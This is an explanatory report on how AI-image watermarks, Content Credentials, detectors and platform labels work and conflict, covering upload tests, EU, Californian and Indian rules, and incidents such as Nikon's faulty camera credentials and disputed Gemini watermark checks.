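The original camera file is usually the most useful evidence. If it shows the same flood without the watermark, the agency can rule out full AI generation and look for an edit or a planted mark. A missing original file proves little, because photographers delete files and sources sometimes send only screenshots.

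A map of where the watermark appears could also help distinguish an edited photograph from a generated one. *Where is the Watermark?* describes a detector that examines a picture block by block and marks the areas that contain a signal. The map is easier to interpret for large images. If the signal appeared only where a lamp post had been removed, that would suggest a small edit. A signal across the whole picture would be less informative, because an editing tool could watermark the entire output after changing one corner.

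For a suspected copy, Young and colleagues recommend comparing fingerprints, as software does when it recovers a lost credential. They also see a role for forensic AI detectors, and estimate that Microsoft's own are about 95% accurate on pictures from known generators if nobody has tried to fool them. Small AI edits are harder to detect, so forensic detectors are least helpful when AI has changed a small part of a real photograph, such as by removing a lamp post.

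The most likely explanation for a contradiction also depends on how common each cause is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency checks a million pictures with camera credentials. One hundred are undisclosed AI-generated pictures, and 20,000 are real photographs with small AI edits that their credentials do not mention. Even a detector that made no mistakes would report 20,100 contradictions, of which only about 0.5% would be AI-generated pictures. If it also raised false alarms on 1% of the unmarked photographs, the proportion would fall to about 0.3%. Disputed results of this kind already occur. In October Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians, although those who posted them denied that AI had made or edited them.

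### Two ways to combine the marks

Software can use the watermark as a backup when the credential is missing, or compare the two marks every time. The best-developed proposals use the watermark mainly as a backup.

Simmons and Winograd (2024), in *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media*, worked out such a procedure for television news. Suppose somebody records a 30-minute programme and posts a 20-second clip. The recording has lost its credential, but the watermark contains a web address and a time code. The platform proceeds as follows:

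1. If the clip has an attached credential from a registered broadcaster and it matches the clip, the platform accepts it and does not consult the watermark.
2. Otherwise, the platform uses the watermark to find the broadcaster's stored credential and verifies its signature.
3. If the stored credential matches the clip, the platform accepts the clip.
4. If it does not match, the platform can fetch the original broadcast and compare the two.

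Simmons and Winograd treat the watermark as durable but untrustworthy, because anyone who handles the clip might have changed it, so they use it only to find a signed record. In the last step, the platform can show the original beside the clip, offer it to the person uploading, or send both to a moderator. This is more helpful than a warning alone, since viewers can see whether someone shortened the clip or changed what the newsreader said. It also avoids alerting people to every harmless change, which Simmons and Winograd fear would teach them to ignore the alerts.

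Microsoft's report arrives at a similar order of checks by a different method. Young and colleagues list 60 combinations of results from credentials, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 give high confidence that the file is the one that was signed and that its record is unchanged. In 16 of these, a valid credential is attached to the file, and the watermark result makes no difference. In the other four, the watermark leads to a stored credential that matches the file exactly. A screenshot of the flood picture would therefore not fall under any of the 20.

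Both procedures would accept the contradictory pictures from the experiment if a trusted company had signed them, because both stop checking once they find a valid attached credential. Microsoft's list also omits an important case, where the attached credential matches the file but the watermark leads to an older credential that does not. One would expect this if somebody altered an AI-generated picture and signed it again. Young and colleagues describe the list as illustrative and, for their highest level of confidence, assume that a company generated and signed the picture in its own secure data centre. The omission matters more for pictures that have passed through several people's software.

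| Procedure | What happens when a trusted credential omits AI and the picture has an AI watermark |
|---|---|
| Simmons and Winograd | The credential is enough; nobody checks the watermark |
| Young and colleagues | High confidence in the credential, whatever the watermark check finds |
| Nemecek and colleagues | The software reports a contradiction |

Microsoft has a good reason not to let the watermark prevail. In one of its scenarios, someone makes a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph to discredit it. A tool that reads only the resulting watermark would label the photograph as AI-generated or modified. A better tool would show a thumbnail of the original and the area that changed, so people could see how little the edit matters. In the reverse scenario, a generated picture has a false camera credential signed with a stolen certificate, and the tool can detect the forgery only if someone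 has reported the theft.

Young and colleagues therefore recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave weaker evidence, such as possible fingerprint matches, to forensic investigators. This would protect the photographer in the first scenario, but in the second it could hide a surviving watermark that would have warned the public. A neutral notice that the marks disagree, with the details of both, would serve people better in either case. It would not accuse the photographer, and it would give a picture editor a reason to ask for the original file.

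When they wrote their paper, Nemecek and colleagues knew of no working system that compared both marks. Public tools have since begun to read both. OpenAI's tool checks for credentials and SynthID watermarks, at first only on OpenAI's own images, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. Google has added credential checks to Gemini, which could already look for SynthID, EBU Spotlight reports. Both companies could therefore build a joint check, but a tool that reads both marks can catch contradictions only if it also compares what they indicate.

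Susser and colleagues would rather use watermarks to measure how much AI content is in circulation than to judge individual items. They compare this to testing a town's wastewater for a disease instead of testing each resident. A music service could estimate the share of AI-generated songs in its catalogue without accusing any particular musician. A few mistakes would then do less harm, provided the service knew roughly how common they were.

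But the errors Dao and colleagues found do not cancel out in a large sample, because the same key affects every item. If a detector flags a third of human-written code, a survey of a code library will greatly overestimate the share written by AI, however many files it covers. The surveyor would first need to run the detector on similar files from before generative AI and subtract the false alarms.

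## What AI generators and platforms do with marks

In the laboratory tests, researchers looked for marks they had added themselves. Outside the laboratory, many AI generators add no machine-readable mark, and platforms overlook or remove many of the marks that reach them. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, posted 17 AI-generated files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube on 21 September 2026. Of the uploads, 52 had a machine-readable mark when posted, and the platforms labelled 34 of those, about two thirds.

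### Fifty image generators before the duties applied

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 image generators well before the EU's marking duties took effect. They took popular websites and phone apps from the top search results, and open models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. They made at least two pictures with each generator, usually a harmless one of a PhD student and an obvious deep fake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata and known watermarks, and checked each company's documentation for mentions of marking.

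The study found a machine-readable mark in pictures from 19 of the 50 generators (38%). It calls this adequate marking, which is generous because five of the 19 marked only some of their pictures. Nine generators (18%) put a visible label in the picture, but five of those let users avoid it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription.

| Kind of service | Tested | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
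|---|---|---|---|
| Company running its own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Service that names the outside model it uses | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Open models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Service that does not name its model | 15 | 3 | 4 |

Most of the marks were weak. Twelve generators wrote metadata, but only five of those included it in a Content Credential. Eight used a watermark. Only Gemini had both metadata and a watermark, so hardly any company was close to having the two layers now expected under the EU Code of Practice.

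The numbers in the last three rows are all low because a company that downloads a model can leave out the watermarking step. Most of the smaller services that named their model ran one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, two developers that publish models for others to use. Both rely on a freely available watermarking program. The researchers found its watermark in pictures from six services that had never mentioned it, but not in pictures from many other services running the same developers' models.

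The 38% is a share of services, not pictures. ChatGPT and an obscure phone app each count once, so the share of all AI pictures with a mark may well have been higher. The researchers could test only for watermarks with a public detector. If a company used a private watermark and did not mention it anywhere, they would have recorded its pictures as unmarked.

### Generators since August 2026

The 17 files from September 2026 are a more recent but much smaller sample. They came from ten widely used tools, and 15 had machine-readable marks. The other two, a picture and a video from Luma, had only a visible watermark. Nine of the ten tools therefore used machine-readable marks. That result is more fairly compared with the ten companies that ran their own models in 2025, eight of which already marked their pictures, than with the 38% figure.

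Signed metadata has become more common. Eleven of the 17 files had a Content Credential that a public checking site could verify. Only four of those also had a watermark that the researchers could read: a picture and a video from Gemini, a picture from ChatGPT and a picture from Runway. OpenAI's video had a credential but no detectable watermark. These results don't show a breach of EU law, because systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply and some companies may use watermarks that outsiders cannot read.

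Companies are further behind on public detectors than on marks. After the EU and Californian duties began on 2 August, the online publication Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 companies with large audiences, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and the voice generator ElevenLabs. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Only one of the existing detectors recognised every picture from its own company's generator. This is easier than recognising a competitor's picture, and much easier than recognising one that has passed through several platforms.

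### What platforms do with marked uploads

Platforms are tested by posting AI-generated files and checking whether a label appears. In autumn 2025, Indicator made 516 such posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

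A second round of testing in March 2026 used more than 200 pictures and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. The table shows those results beside the results of the September test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who waited 24 hours before checking for a label.

| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 | Labelled in September if the file had a valid Content Credential |
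|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 | 11 of 11 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 | 7 of 11 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 | 7 of 11 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 | 3 of 5 |

The two tests used different generators, and the September test used few files and only one account on each platform, so small differences between the columns mean nothing. But Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% is too large to dismiss. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) inferred from the March results that Instagram was reading ordinary metadata but not Content Credentials. By September, Instagram was labelling every file that had a valid credential, so it had probably started reading Content Credentials.

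According to the same analysis, LinkedIn and Pinterest had identical scores in March because each missed one of three generators. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, whose generator states the AI origin in ordinary metadata and not in a credential. Pinterest recognised Meta's and OpenAI's files but missed Google's, because Google used a more complex version of the C2PA format. A Gemini picture with every mark intact could therefore be labelled on LinkedIn but not on Pinterest, purely because of how the software was written. IPTC recommends that generators state the AI origin in both ordinary metadata and a credential.

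The September results are similarly patchy. All four platforms labelled everything from Gemini. Instagram and X labelled the ChatGPT picture, which had both a credential and a SynthID watermark, but TikTok did not, although its published policy lists C2PA metadata among its detection methods. The platforms labelled only one of seven uploads from Kling AI, a Chinese generator that writes metadata in another format. Instagram and YouTube each labelled one of Luma's files, which had no machine-readable mark, so both must have another way to recognise AI content. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026 but has not explained how it works.

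Indicator found that the device used for the upload also affected the result, so the same picture might get a label when posted from one device but not from another.

The evidence for Chinese platforms is thinner. The Oxford China Policy Lab saw unlabelled videos in June 2026, but these do not show whether the platforms ignored metadata in the uploaded files or the files had none.

### What is left in the file afterwards

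Before deleting their posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded the files again where the platform allowed it and repeated their checks. Most of the original metadata and credentials were gone, but the marks that Google's and OpenAI's tools detect had generally survived.

If somebody saves the ChatGPT flood picture from X and posts it on LinkedIn, the copy will have lost both X's label and the credential. If LinkedIn still checks only for credentials, it will find nothing, although OpenAI's public tool would probably detect the watermark.

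TikTok was the only platform in the test to consistently write its own AI label into the file, both as metadata and as a Content Credential. YouTube did so for some videos. This is good practice when the label is correct, because the next platform the file is uploaded to can read it.

### Deepfakes that people actually see

Upload tests show what happens to files that nobody has tried to disguise. To find out what people encounter in practice, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts at the end of August 2026 by searching for 15 subjects related to public risks, such as "war", "storm" and "police", and five terms about AI, such as "deepfake". Three of the researchers then applied the European Commission's definition of a deep fake to a random sample of 500 posts, judging each post as a viewer with little digital experience might see it.

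Among the 400 posts from the searches on risky subjects, the researchers identified 43 deepfakes. Only 14 of these, or 33%, had a label from the platform's labelling system. With so few posts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%, but even at 48%, most such deepfakes would be unlabelled. Identifying deepfakes was also uncertain, as two researchers judging the same post agreed only 84% of the time. Among the deepfakes in the sample with a view count, the median was 160,000 views. Two to four weeks later, only four of the 75 deepfakes found in all the searches had disappeared, so platforms had removed few of them.

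These results are somewhat better than earlier ones. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that in June 2025 the research group AI Forensics, counting AI hashtags as labels, found labels on about half of the AI content in TikTok's top search results and under a quarter on Instagram. Creators had added most of those labels. By August 2026 creators had added only about 40% of the labels on the same two platforms, and the platforms had added the rest.

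Some labels are hard to see. On TikTok and X, all labels appeared directly on the post. But 40% of labels on Instagram and 18% on YouTube appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two extra taps to reach, so people scrolling past don't see them.

### How much a missing mark shows

How far people can trust that an unmarked picture is genuine depends on what share of pictures are AI-made and what share of the AI-made ones have a mark.

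Suppose that half of all pictures are AI-made, that 38% of the AI pictures have a detectable mark, and that no genuine picture has one. Of 1,000 pictures, 500 are then AI-made, of which 190 have a mark and 310 do not. The other 500 are genuine and unmarked. That makes 810 unmarked pictures, and 310 ÷ 810 is 38%. The absence of a mark has lowered the chance that a picture is AI-made from 50% to 38%, which is a poor reason to trust it. (The two figures of 38% are a coincidence.)

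The calculation uses the marking rate from the 2025 study, treating a share of services as if it were a share of pictures. It also assumes that every mark survives and that whoever checks the picture has all the right detectors. Other assumptions give very different answers.

| AI-made share of all pictures | Share of AI pictures with a mark or label | Chance that a picture without one is AI-made |
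|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 38% |
| 50% | 59% | 29% |
| 50% | 90% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% | 6% |

The second row is more realistic for someone viewing pictures on a platform. If generators mark 90% of AI pictures but platforms label only 65% of the marked ones, as they did in the September test, about 59% of AI pictures are labeled (90% × 65%). Better marking by generators therefore helps much less if platforms do not read the marks.

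All four rows are also for a picture chosen at random. Someone who wants to deceive will use a generator that adds no mark, or remove the mark, so an unmarked picture of a politician taking a bribe deserves more suspicion than the table suggests.

### From upload to appeal

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studied the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Eighteen had rules or practices for disclosing and labelling AI content. Together, their policies describe a five-step sequence, though most platforms mention only some of the steps.

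1. **Read the marks.** Nine platforms said that they looked for metadata, credentials or watermarks in uploaded files.
2. **Ask the uploader.** Fourteen required or encouraged users to declare AI content. Most of the large ones limited this to realistic material.
3. **Run a detector.** Five described software that looks for traces of AI in the content itself.
4. **Act on the result.** Thirteen added labels automatically. Platforms can also limit how widely a post spreads, or remove it.
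5. **Hear an appeal.** Only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way to challenge a mistaken AI label.

An error in the first step can pass through all the others. If an AI-generated flood picture lost its credential on another platform, the new platform finds nothing in the first step. If the uploader does not declare the picture as AI-generated either, only a detector can still identify it, and a platform without one publishes it unlabelled. Nobody would notice the error at a later step, because people do not usually appeal against a missing label on their own post.

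A false AI mark on a genuine photograph causes the opposite error, because the platform reads the mark and labels the photograph as AI-generated, whatever the photographer declares. On many platforms, the label is the only consequence. But Medium, a site for essays and articles, does not recommend fully AI-generated articles to a wider audience, and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow bans AI-generated answers. A wrong finding means the author loses readers on Medium or the whole post on Stack Overflow.

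Whether the photographer can correct the error depends on the platform and what triggered the label. TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube all stated in 2025 that users could not remove an automatic label. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, YouTube now lets creators remove a label that came from its internal detection system, but not one based on more reliable signals. This makes sense as a general rule, since credentials are signed and detection results are only estimates. But it doesn't help a photographer whose picture has a forged mark, because that is the kind of evidence YouTube does not let users override.

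A mistaken label can spread to other platforms. If TikTok wrongly labels a genuine video as AI-generated, the downloaded copy may contain TikTok's signed record of AI content. A second platform that reads the record would label the video too, and the two labels would look like independent confirmation even though the second is based on the first. The September test used only AI-generated files, so it could not show how often this happens.

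When a platform labels a post because any one of several checks is positive, the false alarms from each check add up. If two unrelated checks each wrongly flag one genuine photograph in a thousand, together they wrongly flag almost two in a thousand. Requiring both checks to agree would nearly eliminate false alarms, but would miss every AI picture that only one of them detects. Because so many pictures lose marks before reaching the platform, those misses would include most deliberate fakes.

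### False alarms at the scale of a platform

If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine content, a platform that receives 100 million genuine uploads would mislabel 100,000 of them. This assumes that the platform runs the detector on every upload and acts on every result without human review, and that the error rate is the same for all kinds of content. The last assumption is doubtful, since Dao and colleagues found that detectors had far higher error rates on some kinds of material than on others. Those errors would repeatedly affect the same people.

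If all 100,000 people appealed and a reviewer spent five minutes on each case, the reviews would take more than 8,000 hours. That workload is probably why so few platforms offer them.

How much harm 100,000 wrong labels do depends partly on how many correct labels the detector adds. If the platform also received 10 million AI-generated uploads and the detector caught 60% of them, it would add 6 million correct labels, and fewer than 2% of all its labels would be wrong. If there were only 100,000 AI uploads, it would add 60,000 correct labels and 100,000 wrong ones. The detector would therefore be useful on a site full of AI videos but harmful in an archive of press photographs, where few uploads are AI-generated.

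The 0.1% is only an illustration. The upload tests in 2025 and 2026 counted missing labels on AI-generated content but did not check for false labels on genuine photographs. The closest evidence is five posts in the 500-post sample that platforms had labelled as AI, although the researchers found no clear sign of AI after long examination. The platforms may have used marks that the researchers could not see, or they may have been wrong. Auditors could easily check for false labels by adding a few hundred camera photographs to their next test.

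### What platforms publish about conflicting signals

Platforms publish little about how they weigh one signal against another. YouTube's rule on removable labels comes closest to a ranking because it gives marks priority over YouTube's own detector. Instagram and TikTok show whether the creator or the platform applied a label, so viewers can tell a creator's disclosure from the platform's own finding. X does not name any detection method. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Rijsbosch and colleagues describe a platform policy for a file whose camera credential conflicts with its AI watermark.

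The available statistics also show little about how well platforms label AI content. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* counts posts with the company's "AI info" label only if users saw the label or clicked on it. These totals don't show how many AI posts had no label or how many genuine posts were wrongly labelled. EU law also requires platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter it for labelling decisions by the four platforms. Only Instagram's entries were detailed enough to analyse. About 9% of Instagram's decisions from January 2025 to September 2026 concerned synthetic media, and nearly all of those removed a post or reduced its reach.

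### The Digital Services Act

Platforms' duties in the EU come mainly from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets the strictest rules for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess the risks they create for elections, public security, health and fundamental rights, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks.

Article 35(1)(k) of the DSA suggests that platforms put "prominent markings" on deepfakes and give users an easy way to declare them. It defines deepfakes in nearly the same words as the AI Act but, unlike that act, covers manipulation by any technique, so a convincing fake made with ordinary editing software also counts. Because labelling is only one of the options the article lists, a platform can argue that it has dealt with the risk in another way, and an unlabelled deepfake does not in itself prove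 a breach.

The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that labels stay with content when people reshare it. In the September test, only TikTok consistently did something similar for downloaded files.

The two EU laws overlap when a company posts its own deep fake on a platform. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the company may use the platform's labelling tool to meet its AI Act duty. A newspaper that posts an AI-generated picture of a flood on Instagram can therefore switch on Instagram's label instead of printing one across the picture.

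### California's AI transparency law

California's law is more specific about what platforms must do with marks. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) added duties for social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. Under that text, from 1 January 2027 they must:

- detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard
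- tell users when such data reliably indicates that an AI system generated or substantially altered the content, or that a camera or other device captured it
- let users inspect the data, for instance through a link or a download
- not knowingly strip the data or its signature, as far as this is technically feasible

The last duty would prohibit much of what Rijsbosch and colleagues observed in September, at least where a platform could keep credentials and knows that its software discards them. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so 30 days would bring a fine of $150,000. That is trivial for Meta or Google unless the courts count each stripped file as a separate violation.

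The duties clearly cover Content Credentials but less clearly cover a company's private watermark, which may not follow any widely adopted standard. A platform could therefore comply with this law while displaying a camera credential and never checking for a watermark that contradicts it. The word "reliably" gives platforms some room to withhold a credential they have reason to doubt.

The rules for generators changed again on 30 September 2026, when SB 1000 took effect. According to the text that CalMatters (2026) published, the law now applies to generators of any size, not only those with more than a million monthly users. Companies no longer have to offer users a visible label. Their hidden mark must record whether the system created the content or altered it, which would help to distinguish a generated street scene from a real photo with the lamp post removed. A company may also direct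 users to another party's compatible detector, so some of the seven companies that Indicator found without a detector may be able to comply without building one.

SB 1000 is unusual in addressing mismatches directly. Its opening findings state that conflicting visible and hidden provenance information damages trust. The bill gives no procedure for resolving such a conflict, but dropping the visible label removes one way for a generator to cause it.

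Another 2026 bill, AB 2713, proposed changes to the platform duties. According to CalMatters, it would have platforms look for data "associated with" content, which could include a stored credential, as well as data in the file. The April version of *AB 2713* (California State Assembly, 2026) would also have let platforms offer the provenance data as a separate download, in a form that people could not easily attach to unrelated content. Restricting the form is a sensible precaution against forgery, but separating the data leaves the downloaded picture without its record. Platforms preparing for January need to check the bill's outcome before they rely on the 2025 wording.

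### India's declaration rule

India's amended Information Technology Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require large social media services to ask users whether an upload is synthetically generated. The service must then use technical measures to check the answer, and must label the content if either the user's declaration or the check confirms that it is synthetic.

India's rules settle what happens when a user's declaration and the technical check disagree, which the DSA and the Californian law leave open. Either one is enough to require an AI label. China's platform rule also leans towards labelling but uses a weaker notice when the uploader's declaration is the only evidence. The accuracy of India's labels depends heavily on the technical check, because a photographer who truthfully answers "no" can still get an AI label if the detector wrongly flags the photo.

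## Reported incidents in which a mark was wrong or disputed

In upload tests, the testers already know where the files came from, but in a real dispute people have to work out a picture's origin while it is already circulating. Reports of these disputes show that a particular failure can happen, how it spread and what evidence settled the dispute. They cannot show how often the failure happens, because many errors go unnoticed and the press reports only some of the rest. For example, the press will report a wrong label on a former White House photographer's picture but probably not the same label on a hobbyist's.

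| Case | What the marks or checker indicated | What is known about the picture | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's labels, 2024 | "Made with AI" | Real photographs, some with tiny AI edits | Meta changed the wording |
| Samsung's phones, 2025 | AI use, in a visible label and a credential | A real photograph after AI removed lens flare | PetaPixel criticised the design |
| Nikon's camera, 2025 | A valid credential from a camera | AI generated it | Nikon suspended the service and revoked certificates |
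| White House picture, January 2026 | Three different answers from Google's checker | Somebody altered a real photograph, with unknown software | The Intercept corrected its story |
| Swiss portrait, February 2026 | Google AI, according to the checker; manual editing, according to the credential | A real photograph, according to its photographer | Google closed the complaint |
| Pilot in Kuwait, March 2026 | A Google AI watermark | A real event in an AI-enhanced picture | AFP found an earlier version |

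### A camera credential on an AI-generated picture

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera attach Content Credentials, a first for the company. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and at creators whose work requires a high level of trust. It confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended the service, as Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reported the next day.

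Adam Horshack, a photographer, discovered that the Nikon Z6 III would sign pictures it had not taken. His first example was a photograph from a camera that had no certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that within weeks he also had a valid credential on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. A more believable fake, such as a picture of a flooded street, could have passed the same checks.

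This was a more serious failure than photographing a screen. Horshack's file was an exact digital copy of the generated picture, so the camera's record that it had captured the image was false.

About two weeks after the suspension, Nikon told users by email that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. It warned that the credentials, even those on genuine photographs, "cannot be used as proof of provenance", so a photojournalist who had used the feature honestly could no longer rely on it.

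Horshack's files, including the false picture, still passed after Nikon revoked the certificates, because the available checking tools did not check for revocation by default. When he made the tools check, the files failed. Cameras that already had a certificate could also continue signing until they next connected to Nikon's cloud service. Horshack thought Nikon had done all it could, and he asked the developers of one widely used tool to make it check for revocation by default.

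heise online's *Photo news* judged that few fake photographs had probably resulted, because hardly anyone used credentials yet. It suggested that the companies behind the standard test one another's camera software before release. The idea makes sense, because a fault in one maker's camera makes people doubt credentials from all of them. The service was still disabled almost a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

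### Photographs that Meta labelled "Made with AI"

Nikon's camera produced a false record. The marks in the files Meta labeled were often true, but the label Meta based on them was misleading.

Meta introduced its "Made with AI" label in May 2024, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study that Meta supplied. The company used standard signals in uploaded files to determine when AI had been used. Photographers soon found the label on their own photographs. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reported that, in PetaPixel's tests, replacing a "tiny speck" with Photoshop's generative tool was enough to trigger the label. The metadata correctly recorded that somebody had used an AI tool, but the label gave the impression that AI had made the whole picture.

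The best-known complaint came from Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, who found the "Made with AI" label on a picture of a basketball game that he had taken on film 40 years earlier. He suspected that Adobe's cropping tool and the flattening of the image had triggered it, according to The Verge's report, *Instagram’s ‘Made with AI’ label swapped out for ‘AI info’*. If he was right, the editing program had added an AI entry to the metadata for routine work, so the metadata was at fault as well as Meta's wording.

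Meta accepted that retouching tools had triggered its "Made with AI" label on photographs with minor changes. In July 2024 it replaced the label with "AI info", which people could click for an explanation. The new wording was accurate only because it was less specific. A photograph with one repaired speck could now get the same label as a wholly invented scene. The EU Code's optional words "modified" and "generated" would have distinguished them.

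Meta's current rules for advertisements come closer to a solution because they depend on how much AI changed the advertisement. Meta doesn't label minor changes made with its own AI tools, such as resizing or colour correction. It labels advertisements that the tools create or materially edit. The label is usually in a menu, but it appears next to the word "Sponsored" if the image contains a realistic AI-generated person. An exemption for small edits would have prevented many of the 2024 complaints. Putting the label in a menu is a poorer idea, since few people are likely to open it.

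### How Samsung marked a photograph after flare removal

Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, launched in early 2025, could attach both a visible AI label and a Content Credential to a real photograph. PetaPixel's *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* found that the phone added both when a user removed lens flare with its AI tool or used another tool to turn a photograph into a pencil sketch. The phone added no credential to an unedited photograph.

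The two marks on the flare-free photograph agreed, and both were true. The credential also contained an edit history, which could help people understand what the AI had done. But if a platform stripped the credential, viewers would have only the visible label and could mistake a real landscape for an invented one.

Unedited photographs had the opposite problem. The phone gave them no mark, so a checking tool could not distinguish them from AI pictures whose marks somebody had removed. A photographer could therefore have better documentation after using AI than before. PetaPixel argues that phones should focus on marking real photographs, so that people can distrust anything without a credential.

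The first half of that argument is sound, and Google's Pixel 10 shows that a phone can sign ordinary photographs as well as AI edits. The second half goes too far because it would cast doubt on every photograph from an older camera and every copy that lost its credential during an upload. Nikon's fault later that year also showed that a camera credential does not guarantee a real photograph. PetaPixel's article documents how Samsung's phones worked, which shows how a false accusation could start, but it does not name anyone the marks harmed.

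### Three answers about a White House picture

On 22 January 2026, Kristi Noem, the US homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong under arrest and looking composed. Within an hour, the White House posted a version in which Levy Armstrong was crying. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) confirms that the posts appeared in this order and that the White House version was altered.

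The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) went further and attributed the change to Google's AI. Its journalists had uploaded the White House picture, a cropped copy of it and Noem's photograph to Google's chatbot Gemini for a SynthID check. According to Gemini's response, Google's AI had probably generated or modified the first two, and Noem's version appeared to be the original.

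After publication, Google told the journalists that it could not reproduce the result, and they tried again. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) gives the later answers:

- In the second test, Gemini described the crying picture as an authentic photograph and did not mention SynthID, although the journalists had asked for a SynthID check.
- In the third test, less than an hour later, Gemini reported that a SynthID analysis had found no use of Google's AI.

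The second answer was wrong and may not have come from the watermark detector. Gemini also described Levy Armstrong as "looking stoic", which fits Noem's photograph but not the one the journalists had asked about. The first and third answers conflict, so either the first was a false alarm or the third missed a watermark. Outsiders could not easily find out which, because they could check for Google's watermark only through Google's tools.

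None of this cast doubt on the alteration. Noem's earlier version was public, and Levy Armstrong had not cried, according to her lawyer, who was at the arrest. The White House did not deny the change; a spokesman answered, "The memes will continue." Only the claim about Google's software depended on the watermark check, and it remains unresolved. The Intercept changed its headline and article two days later. Google asked for the files and the wording of the question but never explained the discrepancy.

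The journalists had kept screenshots of the answers but not the exact question they asked. Better records would have helped, but a screenshot of a chatbot's reply cannot prove which file the detector examined. A signed result of the kind the EU Code now requires would prove it.

### A Swiss portrait with two accounts of its origin

Georg Berg, a German journalist and photographer, had a similar problem with a portrait of four bearded men in traditional Swiss dress. The exported picture had a valid Content Credential from Adobe that recorded manual editing in Lightroom, a photo-processing program. But Gemini's answer was that Google's AI had edited or generated most or all of the picture. Berg (2026) reported this to Google on 11 February in *Novel Vulnerability Report*.

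Berg had sharpened and brightened the men separately from the background, and he believed the edges had caused the detector's error. In *The original disappears*, he concludes that better craftsmanship makes a false accusation more likely. The evidence for this is thin. SynthID's detector looks for a hidden pattern, not signs of unnatural editing, and part of the explanation came from Gemini, which cannot be assumed to explain its own detector's results accurately. Berg does not report comparing the picture with and without the edits. heise online's *Google's AI Blunder and Fresh Blood for MFT* (2026) repeated the explanation but described no test of its own.

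A fault discovered five months later suggests another possibility. Schenk (2026) found in *Warning* that when a user asked Gemini about a second file in the same chat, it repeated its result for the first. Schenk, a co-founder of the fact-checking site Lead Stories, tested a pair of pictures and then a pair of videos, each with one real and one AI-generated file, in both orders. Gemini was wrong about the second file all four times, flagging the two real files as AI-generated and clearing the two AI-generated ones. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the fault.

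Berg had been using Gemini to generate variants of the portrait when he discovered the result, so Gemini could have applied a finding for one of those variants to the original. Schenk does not link the fault to Berg's case, and nobody has shown that it existed in February. The fault also does not easily explain The Intercept's first test, because Gemini gave different answers for pictures in the same upload. Checking Berg's exported file in a fresh chat would have been a simple test of this explanation.

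Google closed Berg's report within about a minute, with the standard reply "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". Berg took this to mean that Google accepts false labels on photographs. But he had sent the report to a programme for security flaws, which rejected it as outside its scope, so the reply does not show what the watermark team thought of the evidence. Berg had the original camera file, a valid credential and a detailed complaint, but no obvious place to submit them. He warned of lost sales and a damaged reputation, but did not report losing a particular sale.

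He proposed that Google check the credential's editing history before reporting a picture as AI-generated. This would have helped him if his account is right, but it would also have let Horshack's pug pass as a photograph, even if a watermark had identified it as AI-generated.

These failures concern the checker as much as the watermark. In July 2026, Snopes fact-checkers found a SynthID watermark in a widely shared picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, and the picture was indeed fake, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026).

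### A true AI watermark on a picture of a real event

During the war that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026, a correct watermark could also mislead people. One widely shared picture, which some media outlets published, showed a US pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from a jet. The pilot seemed to have only four fingers on each hand, and the news agency AFP found a SynthID watermark in the picture, according to *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026).

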